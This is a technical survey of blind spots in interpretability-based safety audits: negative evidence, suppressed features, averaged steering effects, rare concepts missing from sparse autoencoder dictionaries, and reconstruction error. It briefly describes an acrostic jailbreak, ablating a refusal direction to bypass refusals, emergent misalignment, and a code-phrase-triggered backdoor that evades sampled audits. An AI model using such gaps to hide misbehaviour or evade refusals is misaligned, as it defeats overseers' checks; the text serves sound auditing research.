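### Evidence against an output

A feature whose activation is never negative can still lower an output's score, because its connection to that output can be negative. Suppose three features contribute +5, +1 and −4 to a model's score for agreeing to a request. The net contribution is +2, but a chart showing only the positive contributions would suggest +6.

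The chart would also mislead an auditor about what could change the decision. An auditor would expect from the chart that ablating the +5 feature leaves +1, which still favours agreeing, but the true remainder is −3 if the other contributions stay the same. The missing −4 might come from a feature that detects harm, which a safety auditor would particularly want to see.

Image classification offers an early example of a positive-only display. Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, draws a heat map of the regions that led a network to a class such as "cat". The network's later layers contain feature maps, grids $A^k$ that record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. For each grid, Grad-CAM calculates a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score, which estimates how much the score would rise if the pattern were stronger.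 It then adds up the weighted grids and clips the result:

$L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$.

The ReLU sets every location with a negative total to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used it because they wanted to show what supported the class, and they expected negative locations to belong to other objects in the picture. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class, which made the method worse at locating objects. But on the finished map, a region that counted against "cat" looks the same as one that had no effect, such as a blank wall. The paper recovers the negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients and running the method again. The second map highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

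The effect of clipping depends on when it happens. Selvaraju and colleagues clip after adding up the grids, so a location with contributions of +5, +1 and −4 correctly gets +2. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) describes implementations that discard negative gradients earlier, when calculating the weights, but are still called Grad-CAM. If the gradients are uniform across each grid, these implementations give the same location +6. At a location with only the +1 and the −4, the original method shows nothing, while the altered one shows faint support for the class. A reader who sees only the name "Grad-CAM" can't tell which calculation produced the map.

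*Grad-CAM++* (2017), which presents a later version of Grad-CAM, defends using only positive gradients. Maps that kept the negative gradients did poorly against ordinary Grad-CAM on 2,510 photographs. This is a good reason to drop negative gradients when the aim is to highlight the evidence for a class, but it matters less to an auditor who wants to know which features counted against the model's answer.

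Displays for language models can show both positive and negative effects. A feature's page on Neuronpedia separately lists the tokens the feature makes more likely and those it makes less likely. On one page, the strongest effects are +0.19 and −0.18, so listing only the promoted tokens would omit effects almost as large. Edges in attribution graphs also have signs, but the pruning step ranks nodes by a measure of influence that ignores sign.

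### Features that other features keep off

A graph can show a negative edge only if it includes the feature the edge points to. By default, attribution graphs include only active features, although the dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku contain up to 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that leaving out inactive features means assuming they play no part in a response, and they give a counterexample from the same model.

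When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't recognise the name, so it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. When the question is about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". The difference depends on a group of "can't answer" features that are on by default when the model responds as an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, while features for known people and known answers suppress them. Jordan's name suppresses the "can't answer" features enough to keep them off or weak, so the model answers.

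The same suppression can happen by mistake. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name even though it could not recall a paper. When researchers turned these features down, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and the model eventually declined to answer. The default graph for a hallucination of this kind can show how the model arrived at a title, but not why it answered at all, because the graph omits the suppressed "can't answer" features.

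Further experiments support this account. Strengthening the known-answer features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin. Ferrando (2024), in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, used SAEs to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and steering with them could make the model refuse questions about ones it recognised. However, the circuit is only part of the mechanism. Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to set features well above their normal activations.

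Safety auditors face the same problem when a model fails to refuse. In one jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the user spelled "bomb" with the first letters of other words. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out the word and began to comply before stopping. The graphs showed how it assembled the word, but not why the refusal features had failed to stop it sooner. The researchers had to guess that the model had not yet connected the word with a request to make a bomb. They tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature, and the model could then refuse immediately.

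To find suppressed features, Ameisen and colleagues compare pairs of prompts, such as the questions about Jordan and Batkin, and examine the features that are active on at least one prompt. A feature that is active for Batkin but not for Jordan is a candidate for suppression in the Jordan prompt. The researcher can then add it to the Jordan graph, where its incoming edges sum to less than its threshold. The negative edges come from the features that suppressed it.

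Comparing prompts works only if the researcher already suspects what matters. The Jordan and Batkin prompts differ in how familiar the name is, so they can reveal features that depend on familiarity. If both prompts look equally like tests, they would not reveal a feature that is off because the model suspects a test. Ameisen and colleagues accept that needing a prior hypothesis is a drawback, because their graphs are otherwise useful for exploring a model without one.

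A short preliminary study by Kauvar, in an August 2025 update from Anthropic, shows how the choice of prompts to compare affects which features stand out. Claude 3.5 Haiku, told to be a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, replied that it didn't know. Told to be a graduate student, it answered correctly. In the preschool role, features for speaking as a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature. A feature for hard problems also contributed, but it was active in both roles, so comparing them would not single it out. Comparing the square roots of 27 and 25 within the preschool role would, because the feature is inactive for 25, which the model answers even in that role.

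Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching without a hypothesis by ablating active features and recording which inactive ones switch on. This should work when a feature has one main suppressor. Suppose a feature fires when its input is above zero, and it receives +4 from the default circuit and −5 from a known-name feature. Its input is −1, and removing the suppressor raises it to +4, so the feature fires. If two features each contribute −5, the input is −6, and removing either one still leaves −1. A search that ablates one feature at a time would miss this case, even though the suppression is stronger.

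Studying the connections between features across all prompts doesn't avoid the problem either. Many of these connections are interference, meaning they have no real role in the model's behaviour, and researchers need to filter them out. Keeping only connections between features that are often active together would discard important inhibitory connections, because a feature that consistently suppresses another is rarely or never active at the same time.

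### Opposite effects hidden by an average

Researchers often report the effect of ablation or steering as an average over many prompts. If steering raises a score by 3 on 60 percent of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average is +1. A reader who sees only the average could mistake this for a small, consistent improvement.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of steering on each prompt separately. They tested two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 sets of two-option questions, with each set about one trait or behaviour. For each set, they built a steering vector by averaging the difference between the model's activations on the answer that shows the trait and on the answer that does not. They then added the vector to the model's activations at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

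Each question's slope measures how quickly the model's preference for the trait answer rose as the steering strength increased. A negative slope means that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. The slopes varied widely within every set, with some of them negative, and in several sets almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, reports that the average over a set of questions about belief in gun rights rises smoothly with steering strength, while a significant fraction of the individual questions move the other way. The note also describes an SAE feature that, averaged over all the sentences tested, seemed important for working out which of two people in a sentence received something. But the feature was involved only when the names came in one particular order.

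Some of the variation in steering came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the trait answer was equally often option A and option B. Even so, some vectors worked better when it was A and others when it was B, so a vector that seems to capture a trait may partly capture the option's letter. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in 36 sets of two-option questions. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences that were averaged into the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Both studies used two-option questions and older models, so the share of reversed effects may differ in open conversation with current models.

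An auditor might ablate a feature suspected of suppressing refusals and find no change in the average refusal rate. The feature could still prevent refusals on some prompts and cause them on others. The research note recommends reporting the variance alongside the average, and an auditor could also report the share of prompts where refusals became more likely and the share where they became less likely. The note warns against reducing the variance by removing prompts, because researchers could end up choosing the data to fit their conclusion.

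## Rare concepts and features a dictionary never learned

Ameisen and colleagues could add a suppressed feature back to the graph for the Michael Jordan question only because their dictionary contained that feature. Dictionaries have a fixed size, and training fills them mainly with patterns that occur often. Auditors often look for things that are rare in ordinary text, such as a model working out that it is being tested, so the dictionary may have no feature for the concept they need. Even when the feature exists, it can fail to activate on some examples of the concept, or rank too low for anyone to examine it.

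### Frequency and dictionary size

An SAE's training minimises an average loss over tokens. If a concept appears on a share $p$ of tokens, and giving it its own feature lowers the loss by $g$ on each of them, the feature lowers the average loss by $pg$. A dictionary with room for $N$ features therefore reaches the lowest loss by representing the $N$ concepts with the largest $pg$. A feature for a concept that appears once in 1,000 tokens, with $g = 1$, lowers the average loss by 0.001. For a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens, the reduction is a hundredth of that, even if $g = 100$.

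A dictionary also learns rare features slowly. Each update to a feature's direction averages over many tokens, and tokens where the feature doesn't fire contribute nothing. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that the learning signal is proportional to how often a feature fires.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but their largest dictionary, with about 34 million features, had features for only about 60 percent of them. They also tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they ran a short prompt through the model, took the five most active features on the last token and had a model label them. A human rater then judged whether any label referred specifically to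 the concept.

Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. If $f$ is that frequency and $N$ is the number of features that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, the chance of finding a feature for the concept rose along an S-shaped curve as $fN$ grew, and reached one half slightly before $fN = 1$. The three dictionaries followed roughly the same curve once $N$ excluded features that never fired in the sample.

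| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Features alive | Frequency at which $fN = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, learning concepts ten times rarer takes ten times the features and ten times the tokens, or about a hundred times the computing power. Some of the extra features also represent finer versions of concepts that the smaller dictionary already had. For example, San Francisco had one feature in the smallest dictionary and eleven in the largest.

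The rule is approximate. Templeton and colleagues counted names by searching for the exact word, so the verb "lead" counted towards the metal. They used concepts that a single word can name, unlike "pretending to be less capable". A concept that lacks a dedicated feature can also still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City, but an auditor who searched the labels for "New York City" would not find it.

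The same thing happens with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE features to attributes people had marked in photographs of birds. Very few of the birds had purple underparts. The feature that best matched this attribute retrieved four pictures, none of which showed purple underparts.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts, so researchers can't count everything a dictionary missed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore created artificial activations from known features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 true features to train SAEs with room for 4,096, and assumes that the other 12,288 are left out. Standard quality scores may not reveal such gaps. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, one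 common design explained 89 percent of the variance in the activations, but the similarity between true and learned features averaged only 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match.

Better training may recover more rare features from the same budget. Vafaii and colleagues rescale each update to compensate for how rarely a feature fires, and prove that rare and common features are then learned at the same local rate. On artificial data, their method detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, its features became better at detecting labelled concepts as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 features, while the standard SAEs they tested largely stopped improving. At the largest size, it matched SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens after training on about 6 million. However, no learning rule can recover a concept from text that never includes it, and a sample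 of 6 million tokens has a 55 percent chance of containing no example of a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens.

### What the training text leaves out

Whether an SAE learns a feature for a concept probably depends on how often the concept appears in the SAE's own training text, which researchers choose, rather than in the model's. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two frequencies because they were very similar. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) separated them in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* by training two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of web pages and other documents, and the other on a million conversations with chatbots.

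The researchers already knew what the SAEs ought to find, because earlier work had identified a "refusal direction", the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction from a model's activations makes the model much less likely to refuse. A single feature from the chat SAE reconstructed the direction at least as well as 32 features from the Pile SAE. That feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and removing it bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction.

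The nearest equivalent in the Pile SAE fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful instructions to an assistant, so the SAE learned a feature for the first but not the second. An auditor with only the Pile SAE might have concluded that the model had no specific representation of refusal. A few harmful requests would expose this mistake because the model visibly refuses them, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal has no such check.

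The choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The study covered one small model and one SAE per dataset, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and SAEs.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on activations from two Gemma 2 models reading 195,000 clinical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens, and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance. Their features had labels such as "infectious mononucleosis" and "hair cells in the auditory system", while some of the Gemma Scope features active on the same kind of text responded to "often" or to the articles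 "a" and "an".

Narrowing the text has a price, which Kissane and colleagues measured by testing both of their SAEs on both kinds of text.

| SAE trained on | Variance explained on chat | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Training the SAE on chat raised its score by about 6 points on conversations but lowered it by almost 7 on the Pile. Likewise, an SAE trained on medical text should describe diagnoses well but is unlikely to learn features for hacking or blackmail. An auditor therefore has to know which subject is important before training the SAE, and has to train another for each new subject. Kissane and colleagues had hoped to train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely. As possible alternatives, they suggest very large dictionaries trained on varied text, or ways to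 adapt an existing SAE with little compute.

### Absorption into a narrower feature

Even when a concept has its own feature, that feature can fail to fire on some examples of the concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope feature that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". The SAE has a separate feature for the word "short", and that feature carries the first-letter information instead. The researchers call this effect "feature absorption".

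Because "short" always begins with S, an SAE can represent the word with one fewer active feature by merging "begins with S" into the feature for "short". Suppose the activation for "short" is $a + b$, where $a$ is the direction for "begins with S", $b$ is the direction for the rest of the word's meaning, and the two are perpendicular and of length 1. With separate features, the SAE needs two active at once, each with a value of 1. With a merged feature pointing along $a + b$, it needs only one, with a value of $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is identical, but the number of active features falls from 2 to 1 and their total activation from 2 to about 1.41, so every common sparsity penalty is lower.

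Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial setting with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. They then changed the second feature so that it occurred only alongside the first. The first occurred in 25 percent of samples and the second in 5 percent. The SAE latent for the first feature stopped firing whenever the second was present, so it missed a fifth of the samples containing the first feature.

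An ablation test checked whether the "short" feature carried the spelling information in the language model. Ablating this feature affected the model's answer much more than ablating any other. When only the part of the feature that pointed towards "begins with S" was removed beforehand, ablating the feature no longer had this large effect.

"A Is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer features at a time. Enlarging the dictionary, the obvious way to capture rarer concepts, can therefore make the features for general concepts less reliable. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only when the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

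In a hypothetical audit, a general deception feature might fail to activate on one kind of deception, such as inventing test results, because a narrower feature had absorbed it. If the narrower feature was labelled "software test output", a search for "deception" would not find it. Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because they can check those exactly, and later work such as *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses their spelling test. O'Neill and colleagues object that spelling reveals little about absorption in a specialised subject. It also reveals little about absorption in deception features.

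### Features below the shortlist

Researchers usually rank a dictionary's features and examine only the top of the list. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples from a narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after such training and passed its activations through an SAE with 2.1 million features. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most, about 0.05 percent of the dictionary. They then steered the model with each one and narrowed the list to the ten with the strongest control over misalignment.

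The strongest on the tiny shortlist was a "toxic persona" feature that fires on the speech of morally dubious characters. Raising its activation made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others examined. The feature also gave a warning that the behavioural test missed: its activation rose substantially when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

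The ten features ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 by their rise in activation. A shortlist of 200 would have missed six of them. None ranked between 574 and 1,000, which suggests that extending the same list would have added little. In a partial replication on two smaller open models, researchers did use a list of 200, about 0.15 percent of the 131,072 features. Ablating ten features from that list significantly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them, so those ten did not account for the whole effect.

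The ranking caused a more important omission, because Wang and colleagues looked for features that became more active and so could not shortlist any that became less active. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. The feature with the largest drop, labeled an "assistant persona" feature in the post, fires most strongly at the start of an assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model, a stronger correction than any other feature produced. A reader of the first shortlist would have learned that training on bad advice activates a villainous persona, but not that it also suppresses the usual assistant persona.

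Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, raise another problem. The features that change most need not cause the behaviour, so a shortlist based on change can leave out the most important causes. They rank features by attribution instead:

$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$,

where $a$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ its average over many prompts, $d$ the feature's direction and $g$ the gradient of the model's loss on a given answer. The score is high when the feature is unusually active and more of it would make that answer more likely. They calculated the difference in score between misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts, using 35 pairs. Among the top 100 features on this list, more could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than among the top 100 by change in activation.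 The score is only a linear approximation, however, and calculating it requires examples of the bad behaviour.

Shortlists work well when a few features account for most of a change, which seems to be common after narrow training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that only 7 to 27 percent of features changed at all in four models, and that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the total change. But when features are ranked by average change, those that matter on only a few prompts tend to rank low. A feature that rises by 10 on only one of 44 prompts has an average rise of about 0.23, so it ranks below one that rises by 0.5 on all of them.

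Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because they already knew the behaviour and had prompts that readily triggered it. As a harder test, they ranked features using only the data from the narrow training. The toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm still appeared in the top 100. They do not know how well the later step, finding out which features cause the behaviour, would work without the misalignment prompts.

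### What zero hits can rule out

Rare features can also drop out because a sample is too small. The test for dead features is one example. Most features that stay silent for 10 million tokens may well be useless, and hiding them makes a dictionary easier to browse. But a working feature can also be silent by chance. If it fires on a share $p$ of tokens, the probability that $n$ independent tokens include no firing is

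$(1 - p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$.

A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has a probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, of never firing in a sample of 10 million. If a dictionary contained 1,000 features this rare, the test would count about 370 of them as dead. Labelling such a feature takes even more text, since collecting twenty example passages would require about 200 million tokens on average. Kissane and colleagues looked for examples in about 4 million tokens, a sample in which a feature this rare has a 67 percent chance of never firing.

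The same formula shows how much an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. The 95 percent upper bound is the highest rate at which a result of zero hits would still have a 5 percent chance. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives

$p = \dfrac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$.

If a feature never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens, its rate could still be up to 3 in 10 million. In a model that produces a billion tokens a day, that would be up to 300 times a day. If the feature never fires on 500 prompts, its rate could still be up to 0.6 percent, or 6,000 cases in a million conversations.

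The bound can be too low if either of two assumptions is false. The first is that tokens are independent. Tokens from one document tend to resemble one another, so if the concept usually fills a whole document or is absent from it, 10 million tokens from 10,000 documents may give little more information than 10,000 independent trials. The second is that the feature fires whenever the concept is present. If it fires on only a tenth of the relevant passages, the bound on the concept's rate is $30/n$, ten times higher. If the dictionary has no feature for the concept, finding zero hits puts no bound on the concept's rate.

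A larger sample doesn't help if it leaves out the context that triggers the behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain code phrase, and the phrase never appears in the auditor's sample. The auditor is then certain to get zero hits, whether the model misbehaves on every prompt with the phrase or on none. The miss rate in the formula for a clean result is therefore 1, so the auditor's initial probability doesn't change.

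More generally, let $q$ be the share of real use that falls in contexts missing from the sample. The search limits the rate to $3/n$ in the remaining contexts, but in the missing ones it could be anything up to 100 percent. The bound on the overall rate is therefore

$(1 - q)\dfrac{3}{n} + q$.

If 1 percent of real use is of a kind the auditor never sampled, the bound stays above 1 percent even with a trillion tokens. The auditor also seldom knows this share, $q$. Sampling directly from a suspected context is far more efficient, but the auditor has to think of that context first. If a reliable feature never fires on 300 independent prompts from the context, the rate there is probably below 1 percent.

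## Reconstruction error

A concept that has no feature of its own is still part of the activation. The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, contains whatever the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ leaves out of the activation $x$. Developers usually report the size of this error as a single percentage for the whole dictionary. That percentage can look excellent even when the error contains the information that determines how the model behaves.

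### Fraction of variance explained

The usual measure compares the squared error with how much the activations vary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as

$\text{FVU} = \dfrac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$,

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over tokens. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is $1 - \text{FVU}$. It is 1 if the SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly, and 0 if it does no better than returning the average activation every time. Some papers call it "explained variance" or $R^2$.

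Suppose a model's activations have a total variance of 100 and an SAE has an FVE of 0.95, so its average squared error is 5. One direction in the activations has the value +1 when the model classifies a request as harmful and −1 when it doesn't, each half of the time. The variance along this direction is 1, or 1 percent of the total. If the SAE's dictionary has no feature for this direction, the SAE reconstructs its value as 0 every time. This error accounts for 1 of the 5 in average squared error.

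Suppose a later layer multiplies the value by 10 and adds it to the model's score for refusing, while everything else in the activation adds between −5 and 5. The score is positive for every harmful request and negative for every harmless one, so this direction alone determines whether the model refuses. The direction is entirely in the reconstruction error, and the list of active features contains nothing about harm. Learning the direction perfectly would raise the FVE only from 0.95 to 0.96.

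FVE weights each direction by its variance, but the effect on the output depends on how sensitive later layers are to it. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from 2026, expresses the difference with a linear approximation:

$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g \cdot (\hat{x} - x)$,

where $L$ is the model's prediction loss and $g$ its gradient. A tiny error along a direction with a large gradient can do more damage than a big error along a direction that later layers ignore.

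In real models a single direction can dominate the variance. Many language models produce "massive activations", extremely large values that appear in a few entries of the activation on a few tokens and can be almost the same whatever the text. Because of them, Delisle and Tan found, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along one direction. SAEs rebuild that direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction of everything else is about

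$\dfrac{\text{FVU}}{1 - w_1}$.

When the dominant direction accounts for 99 percent of the variance ($w_1 = 0.99$), an FVE of 99.8 percent leaves 20 percent of the remaining variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had an FVE of 99.96 percent but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Leaving out the first token of each text, where massive activations often occur, solved the problem for Llama-3.1-8B but not for Qwen. Calculating FVE with the dominant direction removed is a more dependable remedy.

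### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

A more direct test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. If the loss rises by 0.5, the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by about 39 percent, since $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$.

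Papers often convert this rise into a percentage called "loss recovered":

$\dfrac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{model}}}$.

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{base}}$ is its loss when something uninformative, such as zeros, replaces the activation. Zeros can severely disrupt the model, which makes $L_{\text{base}}$ very high and almost any SAE look good. In the following invented example, the normal loss is 2.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5.

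| Baseline | Baseline loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation replaced with zeros | 12.0 | 95% |
| Activation replaced with its average | 6.0 | 87.5% |
| Twice the model's normal loss | 4.0 | 75% |

The SAE and the rise in loss it causes are the same in every row. The research log uses the last of these baselines and warns against comparing its scores with those of Bricken and colleagues, who used zeros. Reporting the rise in loss itself avoids this dependence on the baseline.

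FVE and loss also disagree in another case from the log. The log's author trained SAEs with eight active features per token on the middle layers of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. FVE was 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger, yet the reconstruction raised the loss by 66 percent in the smaller model and 76.5 percent in the larger. The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance, so a larger absolute error was a smaller fraction of the variance. The uncertainty ranges for the two losses overlap, and the SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens. With 50 million, the rise in the smaller model's loss halved to 33 percent, while its FVE increased by less than 6 percentage points.

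Prediction loss depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next. If the reconstruction leaves that probability unchanged but swaps the probabilities of the alternatives, the loss stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does change, because it compares the model's probabilities for all possible tokens before and after the replacement. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the rise in loss, the KL divergence and the loss recovered together. All three are averages, though, so rare behaviours barely affect them.

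### Low error with the wrong features

A low error means the features leave out little of the activation. It doesn't show that each feature stands for one concept, and training can even favour features that don't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trace this to the number of features an SAE may use per token. Researchers usually treat that number as a free choice, with fewer features making the result easier to read and more making it more accurate.

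Suppose concept B is present half of the time that concept A is, and each adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, with the two vectors perpendicular. If an SAE can use only one feature, a correct feature for A leaves a squared error of 1 when B is present and 0 when it is absent, or 0.5 on average. A feature that always adds A plus half of B leaves a squared error of 0.25 in both cases. This mixed feature halves the average error, even though it adds half of B when B is absent.

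Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed the same effect with artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active at a time on average. They trained an SAE that could use only 5 features at a time. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is too low, training moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. With a limit of 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly.

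Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for the number at which the dictionary's directions overlap least, since mixed features resemble one another. In Gemma 2 2B, the same number also gave the best detection of labelled concepts from a few features. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active features.

The right setting doesn't guarantee the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial activations in which some features were much rarer than others, and gave each design the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four reached an FVE of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the best recovered 43 percent. On real activations, the paper compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose parts stayed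 at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated tests of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and their FVE was 0.79, compared with 0.85. Scores this close can't be used to establish that training found the model's own concepts.

Repeating the training is another check. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked each dictionary's features by how much ablating them harmed the model. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Each run had rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of features, so an auditor who labelled the most important features would mostly have been labelling features specific to one run. Adding a small penalty on the size of the feature values raised the share of top features with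 a match from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

Better reconstruction may not make the features more useful. The improved SAE in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* detected labelled concepts with 93.71 percent accuracy, against 93.69 percent for the SAE it started from. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B and measured how often the separate effects of features predicted the wrong direction for their combined effect. FVU barely correlated with how often this happened, with coefficients between −0.11 and −0.01 on three tasks.

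### Structure in the error

An auditor can't assume that SAE reconstruction error acts like random noise. In 2024, the researcher Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. He then repeated the test with random points as far from the original activations as the reconstructions were. Across the model's layers, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap remained when he replaced the activation of only one token, so it didn't come from errors adding up over a text.

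This result suggests that SAE errors are concentrated in directions that strongly affect the model. However, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites follow-up work that moved each activation along the difference between two real activations, rather than in a random direction, and found that the gap disappeared. Most random directions probably have little effect on a model because its activations hardly vary along them. SAE errors may therefore be no more harmful than other realistic changes of the same size, though errors with that much effect are still not harmless.

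Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector $e$ from the activation $x$, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map predicted about half of the variance in the error, with a range of 15 to 72 percent across SAEs. It would have failed on new tokens if the error were noise unrelated to the activation. A second linear model predicted only the error's squared length and typically explained more than 90 percent of its variance.

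Part of this result has a trivial cause, which is that SAEs shrink activations. The reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, and if an SAE returned 90 percent of every activation, the error would be $0.1x$ and perfectly predictable. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5, which suggests that SAEs also consistently fail to learn certain directions.

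In practice, the error's predictable length means that an SAE does badly on particular tokens rather than at random. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The average FVE can therefore be 0.95 when reconstruction is nearly perfect on ordinary text but poor on the passages an auditor cares about.

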